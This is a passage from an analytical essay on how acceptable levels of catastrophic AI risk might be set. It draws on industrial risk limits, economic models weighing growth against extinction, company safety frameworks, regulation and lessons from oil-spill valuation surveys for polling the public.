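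But the HSE has a separate standard for large accidents, which it proposed should treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. If that limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed 8 billion people would have to be less likely than one in 800 billion a year. The individual limit allows a risk 80 million times higher. This is only an extrapolation, because the HSE wrote its accident standard for major industrial sites and never extended it to extinction. Still, anyone who borrows a limit from industry has to decide whether to describe the danger by each person's chance of dying or by the number who could die together.

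Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to each AI system or to all of them together. Few people live near more than one nuclear plant, so a separate limit for each plant usually keeps a person's total risk low. But everybody is exposed to every AI system that could cause extinction. If 20 systems each carried an independent risk of one in 10,000 a year, the total risk would be about 0.2% a year, or 14% over 75 years, even though each system met the British limit for the public.

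### Trading growth against extinction

Economists can avoid borrowing risk limits by asking how much extinction risk AI's benefits would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run it and, if humanity survives, keeps the higher living standard forever.

Running the AI for another year raises everyone's future consumption by a proportion *g*, but with probability *δ* it ends everyone's life. The number of people and the length of the future affect the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel out. Society should therefore continue until

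*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life to someone with consumption *c*, measured in years of that consumption. Jones starts from a $10 million value of a statistical life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right-hand side is ten, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough for *v* to rise from six to ten.

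The higher the *risk aversion*, the sooner society should stop risking lives for extra consumption. Risk aversion here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. At 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3, to an eighth.

| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
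|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* would be five, which is below six, so society should never run the AI at any of these levels of risk aversion. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up" and does not present the results as advice on whether to stop AI development.

His second model calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for permanently faster growth. That risk is 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% at risk aversions of roughly 1, 2 and 3, similar to the first model's results. Even an AI that instantly made everyone infinitely rich would justify only a 7.1% risk at a risk aversion of 2, because additional wealth is worth so little to people who are already rich.

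Adding medical progress raises the acceptable risk much more. If the AI also halved the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. Similar reasoning gave Dana a 33% limit when she cared only about her own lifespan and could gain 20 years. Leaving cures out of an economic model can therefore change the result as much as leaving them out of a poll question.

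Giving more weight to the future, through a lower discount rate, can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-wealth case without medical progress, a lower rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction counts as a larger loss. With medical progress, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives. People who agree that future generations matter could still accept very different levels of risk if they disagreed about what AI would do for medicine.

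Jones notes that in his models, a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, as the experiments on humanity's future suggested. Including that view in the models would probably make the limits stricter.

### Why two economic models disagree

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and usually get far lower limits. In one of their scenarios, an AI that takes over the economy either kills everyone at once, with probability *p*, or brings rapid growth with no further danger. Let *W*₀ be the total welfare of a world without such an AI and *W*₁ the welfare of a world where it works well. Society is indifferent when

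(1 − *p*) · *W*₁ = *W*₀

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

With 30% growth a year and future welfare discounted at 3%, that risk is 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. At a risk aversion of 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner think values above 1 best fit the evidence on individual behaviour. But they warn that this evidence concerns how people spread consumption over time, and that nobody knows whether the same values apply to humanity's attitude to extinction.

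The paper's text gives the middle result as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%. Someone seems to have added a percentage sign without multiplying by 100. The limit in the text is therefore 100 times stricter than the model's.

At a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk of AI catastrophe is 4.9% in Jones's second model and about 0.001% in Growiec and Prettner's, even though Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth from AI. The gap seems to come mainly from different assumptions about the value of life. Jones adjusts his model so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption at every level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has no value at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and let the level of risk aversion determine its value at higher consumption.

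Working backwards from their results puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption if risk aversion is 1, about 430 if it is 1.5 and about 47,000 if it is 2. Replacing the 47,000 years with Jones's six, and changing nothing else, would raise the acceptable risk from about 0.001% to 7.8%. This nearly 7,000-fold difference comes from an assumption that most readers of the headline result would not notice.

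In the experiments described earlier, only the switch from percentages to odds with rare examples moved an answer further, and that answer concerned beliefs about extinction, not tolerance of it. Economists' assumptions are easier to check than a respondent's reasoning, since anyone can change a number and run the model again. But a government that chose a model because its limit seemed reasonable would be relying on its own intuition about acceptable risk rather than on the model.

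Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes people rich and then certainly kills everyone at a known later date. With the same growth and discounting, society would accept this if the date were at least 42 years away when risk aversion is 1, at least 196 years away when it is 1.5, and at least 379 years away when it is 2. A survey covering only the next century would record no risk in the last two cases.

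The calculation also leaves open whose risk aversion should count. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to such risks. Competition could push them to accept even more risk. The risk humanity takes could then be well above both the model's threshold and the level the average person would accept.

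### From a life's value to a safety budget

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person. That is more than the average American's yearly share of economic output, about $85,000. But it pays for protecting the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the cost could be spread over that time, and Jones concludes that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be justified.

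A high value of life isn't enough to justify spending, because the money also has to reduce the risk. If *s* is the share of output spent on safety, his model gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1% increase in spending. With a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the formula implies that people should spend about 1.8% of output. The full model assumes that spending is more effective and gives 15.8% of output a year for ten years. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. Some combinations of a low risk and ineffective spending justify no spending.

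None of these figures is a limit on risk, and converting them into one requires accounting for how much more people demand to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it. In the studies of money described earlier, they demanded about seven times as much. At that ratio, if people would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, $100,000 of benefits from AI would justify a risk of only 0.14%.

The $100,000 figure is also extrapolated from values based on much smaller risks, and payments should rise in proportion to the risk only while they are small compared with people's wealth. Jones's full model accounts for this by treating each dollar spent on safety as a greater sacrifice when people have less left to spend. But the model can't be used to determine whether people value avoiding extinction in the same way as avoiding a car crash.

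Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, doubts that adding up the value of individual lives gives the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. This method assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as all the separate deaths together. It also ignores who benefits from the spending. Airbags mostly protect the citizens of the government that pays for them, but preventing an AI catastrophe protects the whole world, so the government that pays for it receives only part of the benefit.

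Chevalier uses asteroid defense to estimate what a government pays to prevent extinction. She estimates that the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a substantial part of it is 2.4 in a million, and guesses that American efforts to track and deflect asteroids have halved it. By these figures, the efforts lower the risk over ten years by 12 in a million, which means about 4,080 fewer expected deaths in a population of 340 million. The government spent roughly $3 billion on them, or about $0.75 million per American life saved. Jones's comparable benchmark is $7.5 million, which is lower than $10 million because it counts only the years of life left after the decade of spending.

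The asteroid figure depends on several rough guesses, and it reflects what Congress was willing to spend, which may differ from what the public wanted. In a 2023 survey Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said the agency should not do it. She suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or that they may care a lot but find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on such an unlikely event. If the second explanation is right, low spending is poor evidence of a high tolerance for extinction risk.

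### What experts thought should justify a limit

Schuett and colleagues asked experts which of these methods they would use for AI. About 130 respondents answered the questions on justification, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Expert opinion averaged 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. The differences are too small to show that experts prefer one of the three. Basing limits on people's preferences averaged −0.02, so respondents as a group neither agreed nor disagreed.

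That last statement was about preferences revealed by behaviour, such as the risks people take when they drive, which is close to Starr's method. It is little evidence of whether experts would want to use a survey like the Australian one. Someone could reject driving risks as a guide to AI risks because motorists choose to drive, and still think people should have a say in a risk they can't avoid.

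For expert opinion, however, the statement did propose eliciting risk tolerance, by surveying "a diverse set of experts" on how much risk they considered acceptable. Like a survey of the public, such a survey would need a time horizon, a response scale and a description of the benefits. Experts may also be susceptible to framing effects, as the physicians in the lung-cancer experiment were.

The experts wanted input from many groups in setting thresholds. Support was strongest for academic and research institutions, at 1.43, compared with 1.12 for AI companies, 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks, and 0.66 for the public. The people most affected by discrimination or job losses may be a small part of the public, but extinction would affect everyone, so it is unclear from the survey which of the last two scores would apply to it. Some respondents also worried that the public often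 lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

Experts tended to agree that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82), and more strongly that the lack of reliable risk estimates makes thresholds hard to set and apply (1.23). They supported using risk thresholds to inform decisions about releasing a system (1.22), but were evenly balanced on a statement that the estimates are too unreliable for exceeding a threshold to automatically block a release (0.00).

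Respondents gave clearer answers about who should set the threshold. They favoured panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people (1.08), and firmly opposed leaving it to AI companies alone (−1.43). The sample came mostly from an expert network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and from AI researchers at leading institutions, so it may not represent experts generally.

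### From a risk limit to a capability test

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. For example, a regulator might decide that AI must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. If analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack, a model could raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.005 percentage points. The company would then identify test results that indicate this much help, and add safeguards or withhold the model if the model reached them.

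Each step depends on an estimate. If 200 groups would make the attempt, the permitted help falls to a tenth. The limit can also sound strict or lax depending on the wording. If the yearly chance of such an attack is already 1%, the same increase can be described as "0.1 percentage points" or "a 10% rise in the risk of mass murder".

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should play a more direct part as estimates improve, and they consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define them. Companies mostly start with capability thresholds instead. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these are easier to measure than risk thresholds. A company that uses capability thresholds doesn't have to state how much risk it accepts, but it still accepts some. If it withholds models that give expert-level help with weapons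 and releases slightly weaker ones, it has decided that the danger from the weaker ones is tolerable.

### What regulators ask of companies

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and treats training with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a sign that a model may pose such a risk. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, developers define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. They may add estimates of risk to the tiers. They must explain how they judge whether the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

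The code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. It asks developers to say whether outside bodies, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, but it doesn't require them to ask the public how much risk is acceptable. The developer therefore decides first what level is acceptable, although the EU's AI Office receives the framework and can question it.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and each violation of that framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The HSE's standard for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum probability of one in 5,000 a year. California's definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't specify a probability.

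### What the companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No company scored more than 22% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored below 10%.

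No framework combined a severity of harm with a maximum probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't specify how likely such harm could be before it would stop. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, also without a probability, and it set no tolerance for loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk that an AI pursues the wrong goals, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

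These limits don't include a probability, so nobody can compare them with a forecast or with the 1% risk that half of the Australians refused. A company could tolerate either a 0.001% or a 10% chance of thousands of deaths without contradicting its framework, because the harm is equally severe in both cases.

Under some frameworks, companies judge a model against what rivals have already released. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allow the company to consider competitors' safeguards when deciding whether its own are adequate. This works like changing the reference point in a framing experiment. Suppose six companies release equally capable models, any one of which would, on its own, raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Withdrawing one model would leave the risk almost unchanged while the other five remained, so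 each company could describe its own contribution as close to zero.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had sought outside guidance, including public input, when setting their risk tolerance. Nearly all scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to relevant research and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. The review covers only the frameworks, so a company could have consulted people without saying so in its framework. SaferAI, the organisation behind the review, had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework.

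Parts of the review are now out of date. It scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with a third version in February 2026. It did not score Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, because that document was less comprehensive. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, the highest of the 12, may therefore no longer reflect its commitments.

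British nuclear regulation let the public respond to a proposed risk limit, so people didn't have to come up with a probability on their own. After a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, the inspector recommended that the HSE publish its views on tolerable risk for public discussion. The HSE did so in 1988, giving its reasons for the limit and comparisons with other dangers, and revised the document in 1992 after receiving comments.

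## Whether unstable answers can still inform a threshold

In the Sizewell consultation, the HSE proposed a limit and people commented on it. Researchers who ask about acceptable AI risk want people to supply the limit themselves, but the experiments suggest that people's answers would depend on how the question is worded. One response is that people have no fixed tolerance to measure. Another is that their comparisons remain useful even if their numbers don't. A third is that anyone exposed to a risk deserves a say, however badly surveys measure their views. Economists argued over similar questions in the 1990s, when they had to put a price on oil spills.

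### Whether there is a tolerance to measure

In his 1995 review, Slovic says he thinks people often form their preferences only when asked about them. He compares them to the pitches of a baseball umpire who insists that they are nothing until he calls them. Fischhoff raised the same possibility in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* If they are right, a stated limit of 1% for AI risk reflects both the respondent's values and the design of the questionnaire.

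Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein found strong evidence for this view in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. Another gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. But when participants named a selling price for each, they set a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize 88% of the time. Even people who had chosen the safer bet set a higher price on the other one 87% of the time.

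A later experiment traced about 90% of such reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing. Naming a price seems to make people think about amounts of money. The share of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were film passes or restaurant dinners instead of money. Naming a percentage for AI risk might similarly draw attention to the percentages in the question and away from the deaths and the cures.

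People whose answers are unstable may still have preferences to report. The casino bets were worth the same on average, so participants had no strong reason to prefer either. Few people would have reversed their preference if one bet had been worth 9 chips and the other 900. Even if Dana, the nurse from earlier sections, has no exact limit, a survey might rule out some limits that are clearly too high for her.

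### Whether comparisons survive

People's comparisons are sometimes much more stable than their numerical answers. Students still ranked products sensibly even though the prices they would pay depended on an arbitrary starting figure. The ratio between the graduates' median estimates for extinction from AI and from all causes was also similar whether they answered in percentages or in odds.

But rankings can also reverse, as they did in the road-safety experiment when people filled in a missing number instead of choosing. Slovic reports a similar reversal for delayed payments. 74% of participants chose $1,600 in 18 months over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher value on the later payment when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each.

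The order seems to hold as long as people answer by the same method, so a survey that used one method throughout could show whether people accept more risk for new medicines than for cheaper software. It would be less reliable for deciding between a cautious AI policy and a fast one. Slovic and his colleagues found that people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they fill in a missing number, perhaps because a choice based on that feature is easier to justify. If most people consider survival more important than growth, the public will look more cautious in polls where people choose between options than in polls where they give a figure. The Australian question about delaying AI offered such a choice.

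### The dispute over oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Many Americans who would never visit the coast still cared about it, but that loss had no market price. The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey, which asked people what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. Carson, who worked on the survey, reports in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that its estimate was about $3 billion, compared with $4 million for lost recreation. Exxon saw the results and settled for approximately $3 billion. It also sponsored research by critics, who concluded that the method was unreliable.

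The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the rules for future spills, so it asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics to assess the method. The panel took the criticism seriously in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993). In one study it cites, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The questionnaire's wording may partly explain this, because it described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which sound similar.

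The panel argued that internal consistency was the least anyone should require of the answers, because nobody could check them against real payments. The same applies to AI, since no record of behaviour shows how much extinction risk people would accept. The left-hand column below lists the faults that would have led the panel to call a survey unreliable, and the right-hand column adapts them to AI.

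| Fault in an oil-spill survey | Comparable fault in an AI survey |
|---|---|
| Many people don't take part or don't answer the main question | Many people don't name a risk limit |
| Answers respond too little to the size of the damage | Acceptance hardly changes between a 0.1% and a 10% risk |
| Respondents don't understand the task | Respondents confuse a yearly risk with a total |
| Respondents don't believe the environment will recover fully | Respondents don't believe AI will bring the stated benefits |
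| Researchers don't ask why people voted yes or no, or the reasons ignore cost and value | Researchers don't ask for reasons, or the reasons ignore the risk and the benefits |

The panel also wanted long personal interviews, reminders of what else people could do with their money, and samples from several dates. It thought technical experts should do any calculations about losses over time, because respondents probably couldn't do them. In an AI survey, this would mean asking about one clearly described period and leaving analysts to convert the answer to other periods.

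The panel concluded that, under these conditions, estimates could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It did not expect a court to adopt the survey's figure. Each side would argue about how much the questions had raised or lowered answers, and the panel doubted that any mechanical correction could settle that dispute.

### What happened after the panel

None of the surveys the NOAA panel considered had followed its guidelines or tested whether answers responded to the size of the damage. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, reported the first survey that did both. They asked 2,810 Californians about chemical pollution off Los Angeles. One group considered a plan that would speed up four species' recovery by 45 years, and another considered one that would speed up two species' recovery by ten years.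 People were willing to pay less for the smaller plan, so the survey passed that test. But the plans differed so much that the result shows only that respondents noticed a large difference.

Later results were less clear. For *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked random groups what they would pay to prevent one of four oil spills in Arctic Norway. The average rose from 1,086 kroner for the small spill to 1,869 for the very large one, which was the only statistically significant difference between any two spills. Answers varied more clearly with spill size after the researchers accounted for how likely respondents thought the prevention plan was to work. They also found 13 explanations in earlier research for a weak response to size. Some are compatible with sensible preferences. For example, people may value each extra stretch of clean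 coast less than the one before.

Economists still disagree about how much stated payments must rise with the damage. The panel said in 1994 that it objected to answers that were "implausibly unresponsive", which leaves room for judgement. Some researchers want payments to rise by at least 0.2% or 0.5% for each 1% increase in the damage, while others accept any clear increase. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues responded to one such set of criteria in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016).

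A stricter test for AI could use a survey that keeps the benefits the same but multiplies the number of deaths in a catastrophe by ten. A person who gives every death equal weight should then accept a probability only one-tenth as high. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should lower their limit even more if the larger catastrophe kills everybody.

Hausman (2012), writing in the same journal issue as Carson, concluded that contingent valuation had gone from dubious to hopeless. An OECD chapter lists his main objections: people say they would pay more than they really do, their answers vary too little with the size of what they are valuing, and they demand far more to accept a loss than they would pay to prevent it. He believed that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly" and that their answers should have "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers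 solved these problems. He preferred to rely on experts' estimates of the cost of restoring the environment and on the political process.

Carson replied that people behave in many of the same odd ways in markets. He also pointed out that leaving a loss out of an analysis amounts to valuing it at zero, while banning an activity outright amounts to giving the loss unlimited value. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) argued that dismissing the method was unwarranted but did not claim to have settled the debate. Both main parties had connections to the original case, as Alaska had paid for Carson's survey and Hausman had edited the papers from Exxon's conference.

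Carson's point about omission applies to AI, because a government that never asks about acceptable risk still accepts some level of it. But in the oil-spill surveys, people's incomes limited what they could pay, and a court can still use an estimate that is wrong by half. Answers about tiny probabilities have no comparable limit. If tolerance shifts with the response scale as much as beliefs about extinction did, two surveys could disagree by a factor of hundreds of thousands, which would give a regulator no usable starting point.

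### Whether people are owed a say

Even when a patient's preference about surgery depends on how the doctor describes it, the doctor doesn't take over the decision. Slovic discusses the philosopher MacLean's work on informed consent in medicine. MacLean accepted that patients often form their preferences during the consultation, so the doctor helps create the wishes she is supposed to respect. He proposed a longer, more interactive conversation in which the doctor avoids dominating the patient.

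People exposed to an AI catastrophe have a similar claim to be heard, but they can't each refuse the risk as a patient can refuse an operation. If every person had a veto, the limit would be zero, because some people would accept no risk. They must therefore have their say by sharing in a collective decision.

Wording can affect votes too. The NOAA panel observed that real referendums are subject to most of the effects found in attitude surveys, and that people still take their results as evidence of what voters want. But a referendum also has authority because every voter can take part, both sides can campaign and everybody knows the rules beforehand, none of which is true of a poll of 1,000 people. If a government picked the most convenient wording and announced the result as the public's limit, it would be using people's answers without giving them much say.

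People's right to be heard is a good reason to consult them, hold votes or leave the decision to elected representatives, but it doesn't make the median survey answer more accurate. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues drew a similar distinction. They supported public input but were evenly divided on whether to base limits on people's preferences.

### Asking more than one way

Researchers can measure the instability by varying several features of the question in one split-ballot survey. Two frames, two periods and two anchors make eight versions, and each respondent sees one. With 2,000 respondents, only 250 see each version, but 1,000 see each frame. A difference of about 4.4 percentage points between the two frames would be statistically significant, while a difference between two single versions would have to be nearly nine points. The design can also show whether one effect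 depends on another, for example whether an anchor has more influence when the question describes deaths.

Another approach is to show the same person both frames. If Dana accepts a 2% risk after reading about survival and 0.5% after reading about deaths, an interviewer can show her both answers and ask whether she wants to change either. She may settle on 1%, or say that she doesn't have an exact limit.

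The evidence for this approach is mixed. Few people showed a framing effect when they saw both versions of the disease problem one after the other, but in Frisch's experiments many of those whose answers had changed saw no need to make them agree. The NOAA panel rejected asking each respondent to value damage of several sizes, because respondents would then make their answers consistent artificially. Dana might settle on 1% just to look sensible. Researchers could check this by randomly varying which frame comes first. If people who see the survival frame first still settle on a higher figure than those who see the other frame first, discussing the two answers has hidden the framing effect without removing it.

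Several comparison risks might also work better than one. Arrow and colleagues suggested that the government value a few standard oil spills, from small to large, so that later respondents could say where a new spill fell among them. They based the idea on market research, where surveys predict relative demand for new products better than absolute demand. In an AI survey, respondents could say, for each of driving, nuclear power, dams and asteroid strikes, whether AI should be safer or could be riskier. They would then have no obvious figure to copy, as they would if flying were the only comparison. Some might still choose the lowest risk listed, as some people did in the extinction survey. Giving random groups different lists would show how much the choice of list affects the answers.

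### Votes at different levels of risk

The NOAA panel expected open-ended questions about how much people would pay to produce "erratic and biased" answers, because people seldom have to put a price on a public good and nothing stops them from exaggerating. Questions about acceptable AI risk have the same problem, since a respondent who wants a ban can write zero and an enthusiast can write 50%. The panel preferred to have people vote for or against a plan at a stated cost. Carson argues that people have no reason to vote dishonestly if they think the government might use the result and their vote doesn't affect later offers.

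For AI, each respondent would vote on one randomly assigned level of risk. Researchers could then fit a curve to the share who accept it:

share accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* · *x*))

Here *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the risk, so it rises by 1 when the risk rises tenfold. Half of the people accept the risk when *x* = −*a*/*b*, which gives the median limit. In the earlier example, acceptance fell by five percentage points for each tenfold rise in risk, so *b* is about −0.2. An error of 0.1 in *a*, which corresponds to 2.5 percentage points of acceptance, then changes the median limit by a factor of about three.

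Answers to such hypothetical votes are often messy. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reanalysed 120 data sets from 51 studies that used a single yes-or-no question. In 22% of the comparisons between price levels, the share saying yes rose with the price. These increases may be largely due to chance, because the average study had only 71 people at each price. The results also depended on the statistical method, with one common way of calculating the average payment giving figures four times higher than another.

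On average across the studies, about 23% of people still said yes to the highest price, so researchers learned little about how much more those people would pay. An AI survey should therefore include risks that nearly everybody would accept and risks that nearly everybody would refuse, and researchers should report the median, which depends less on extreme answers than the average does. Asking each person to vote again at a higher or lower risk would provide more information, but Whitehead and colleagues warn that the first amount then influences the second answer, so using a larger sample is safer.

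### Deliberation

Giving people more time and information might help them set a considered limit, but ordinary consultations seldom do this. Gregory argues that asking hundreds of people to speak for ten minutes or send a short comment invites superficial answers. Officials end up with a long list of concerns but no clear statement of what matters most.

A more structured approach splits the decision into parts, such as deaths, health and economic growth, and asks people to weigh them against each other. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, combined this with group discussion in two forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany. Gregory and colleagues recommended similar methods for environmental damage. They wanted survey designers to help people build a value they can defend, rather than look for one that already exists.

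The Harvard event in March 2026 gives some idea of how discussion can change views about AI. Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed the subject with a moderator who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. People also became more confident in their answers.

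The survey is weak evidence about deliberation because it measured how large people believed the risk was, not how much risk they would accept. It also had no comparison group, and only one side had a speaker. But it shows that people can become more confident in a figure while the figure is changing, so greater confidence after a discussion does not mean researchers have found a stable limit.

A better test would randomly assign people to a balanced discussion or to none, then give half of each group the survival wording and half the death wording. If discussion helps people form a firmer limit, the gap between the two wordings should be smaller among those who took part. A change in the average limit would show only that the discussion had moved people in one direction.

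### Eight versions of one question

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 adults for the highest chance they would accept of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In the question, the researchers list the medical benefits and explain that the risk and the benefits would last 20 years and be the same every year.

Half of the respondents read about the chance of avoiding a catastrophe (the gain frame) and half read about the chance of having one (the loss frame). Half give a yearly limit on the risk they would accept, and half give a limit for the full 20 years. Before answering, each person considers whether a particular risk, the anchor, would be acceptable. The low anchor is 0.1% over 20 years (0.005% a year), and the high anchor is 10% over 20 years (about 0.5% a year). The last column converts each median to a 20-year total.

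| Frame | Period | Anchor | Median limit | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | One year | Low | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Gain | One year | High | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Gain | 20 years | Low | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gain | 20 years | High | 2% | 2% |
| Loss | One year | Low | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Loss | One year | High | 0.1% | 2% |
| Loss | 20 years | Low | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Loss | 20 years | High | 1% | 1% |

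The medians run from 0.05% to 3.9%, a factor of nearly 80. The anchor has the largest effect. The high anchor raises the median about tenfold in three of the four comparisons and twentyfold in the other. The gain frame and the yearly period each double the median in most comparisons.

The average of the eight results should not be treated as the public's tolerance. Their ordinary average is 1.2%, while their geometric mean, which suits numbers that differ by multiples, is 0.6%. Both would probably rise if the researchers replaced the 10% anchor with 30%.

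The researchers should report the whole range of medians and allow for sampling error. With 250 people per version, the 95% confidence interval for a median runs from roughly the 110th lowest answer to the 141st. If, for example, the interval for the lowest median starts at 0.02% and the interval for the highest ends at 6%, they should report a range of 0.02% to 6%.

A regulator could compare proposed limits with this range:

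- **A limit of 10% over 20 years** lies above all of it. In every version, most respondents wanted a stricter limit, so the regulator could say that 10% allows more risk than most of them would accept under any wording tested.
- **A limit of 1%** lies inside it. Supporters and opponents could each cite versions that favour them, and the survey can't settle the matter.
- **A limit of 0.001%** lies below all of it. Most respondents would have accepted more risk, so the regulator couldn't justify this limit by saying that the median respondent demanded it. There could still be other reasons for it, such as the interests of future generations or of people in other countries.

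The regulator could use the range in the same way to judge an estimate of the danger. If forecasters put the chance of the same catastrophe over the same 20 years at 8% to 15%, the risk would exceed the median limit in every version. An estimate of 1% to 5% would overlap with the range, so it would not settle whether the risk exceeds the limit.

Adding more versions can widen the range but not narrow it, so if all eight versions are fair, a limit of 1% will stay inside it. The results for 10% and 0.001% could change, because a version with larger benefits might produce a median above 10%, and an odds scale with rare examples might produce one far below 0.001%.

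Because the choice of versions matters so much, people who disagree about AI regulation should agree on the versions in advance. The NOAA panel similarly recommended that both sides in a court case approve a survey's critical features before anyone runs it. People should also agree on the versions before they see an estimate of the risk, since otherwise they could choose ones that make the estimate look acceptable or unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise places setting criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before any analysis of how large the risks are.

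They might also need a rule for doubtful cases. The NOAA panel told researchers to choose the design that gave the lower payment whenever they were unsure, because it expected people to exaggerate. For AI, the cautious choice is less obvious. Someone worried mainly about extinction would use the lowest median, 0.05%, while someone worried about patients waiting for cures might use the highest, 3.9%. Because each figure is a median, up to half of the people who answered that version would still have wanted a stricter limit.
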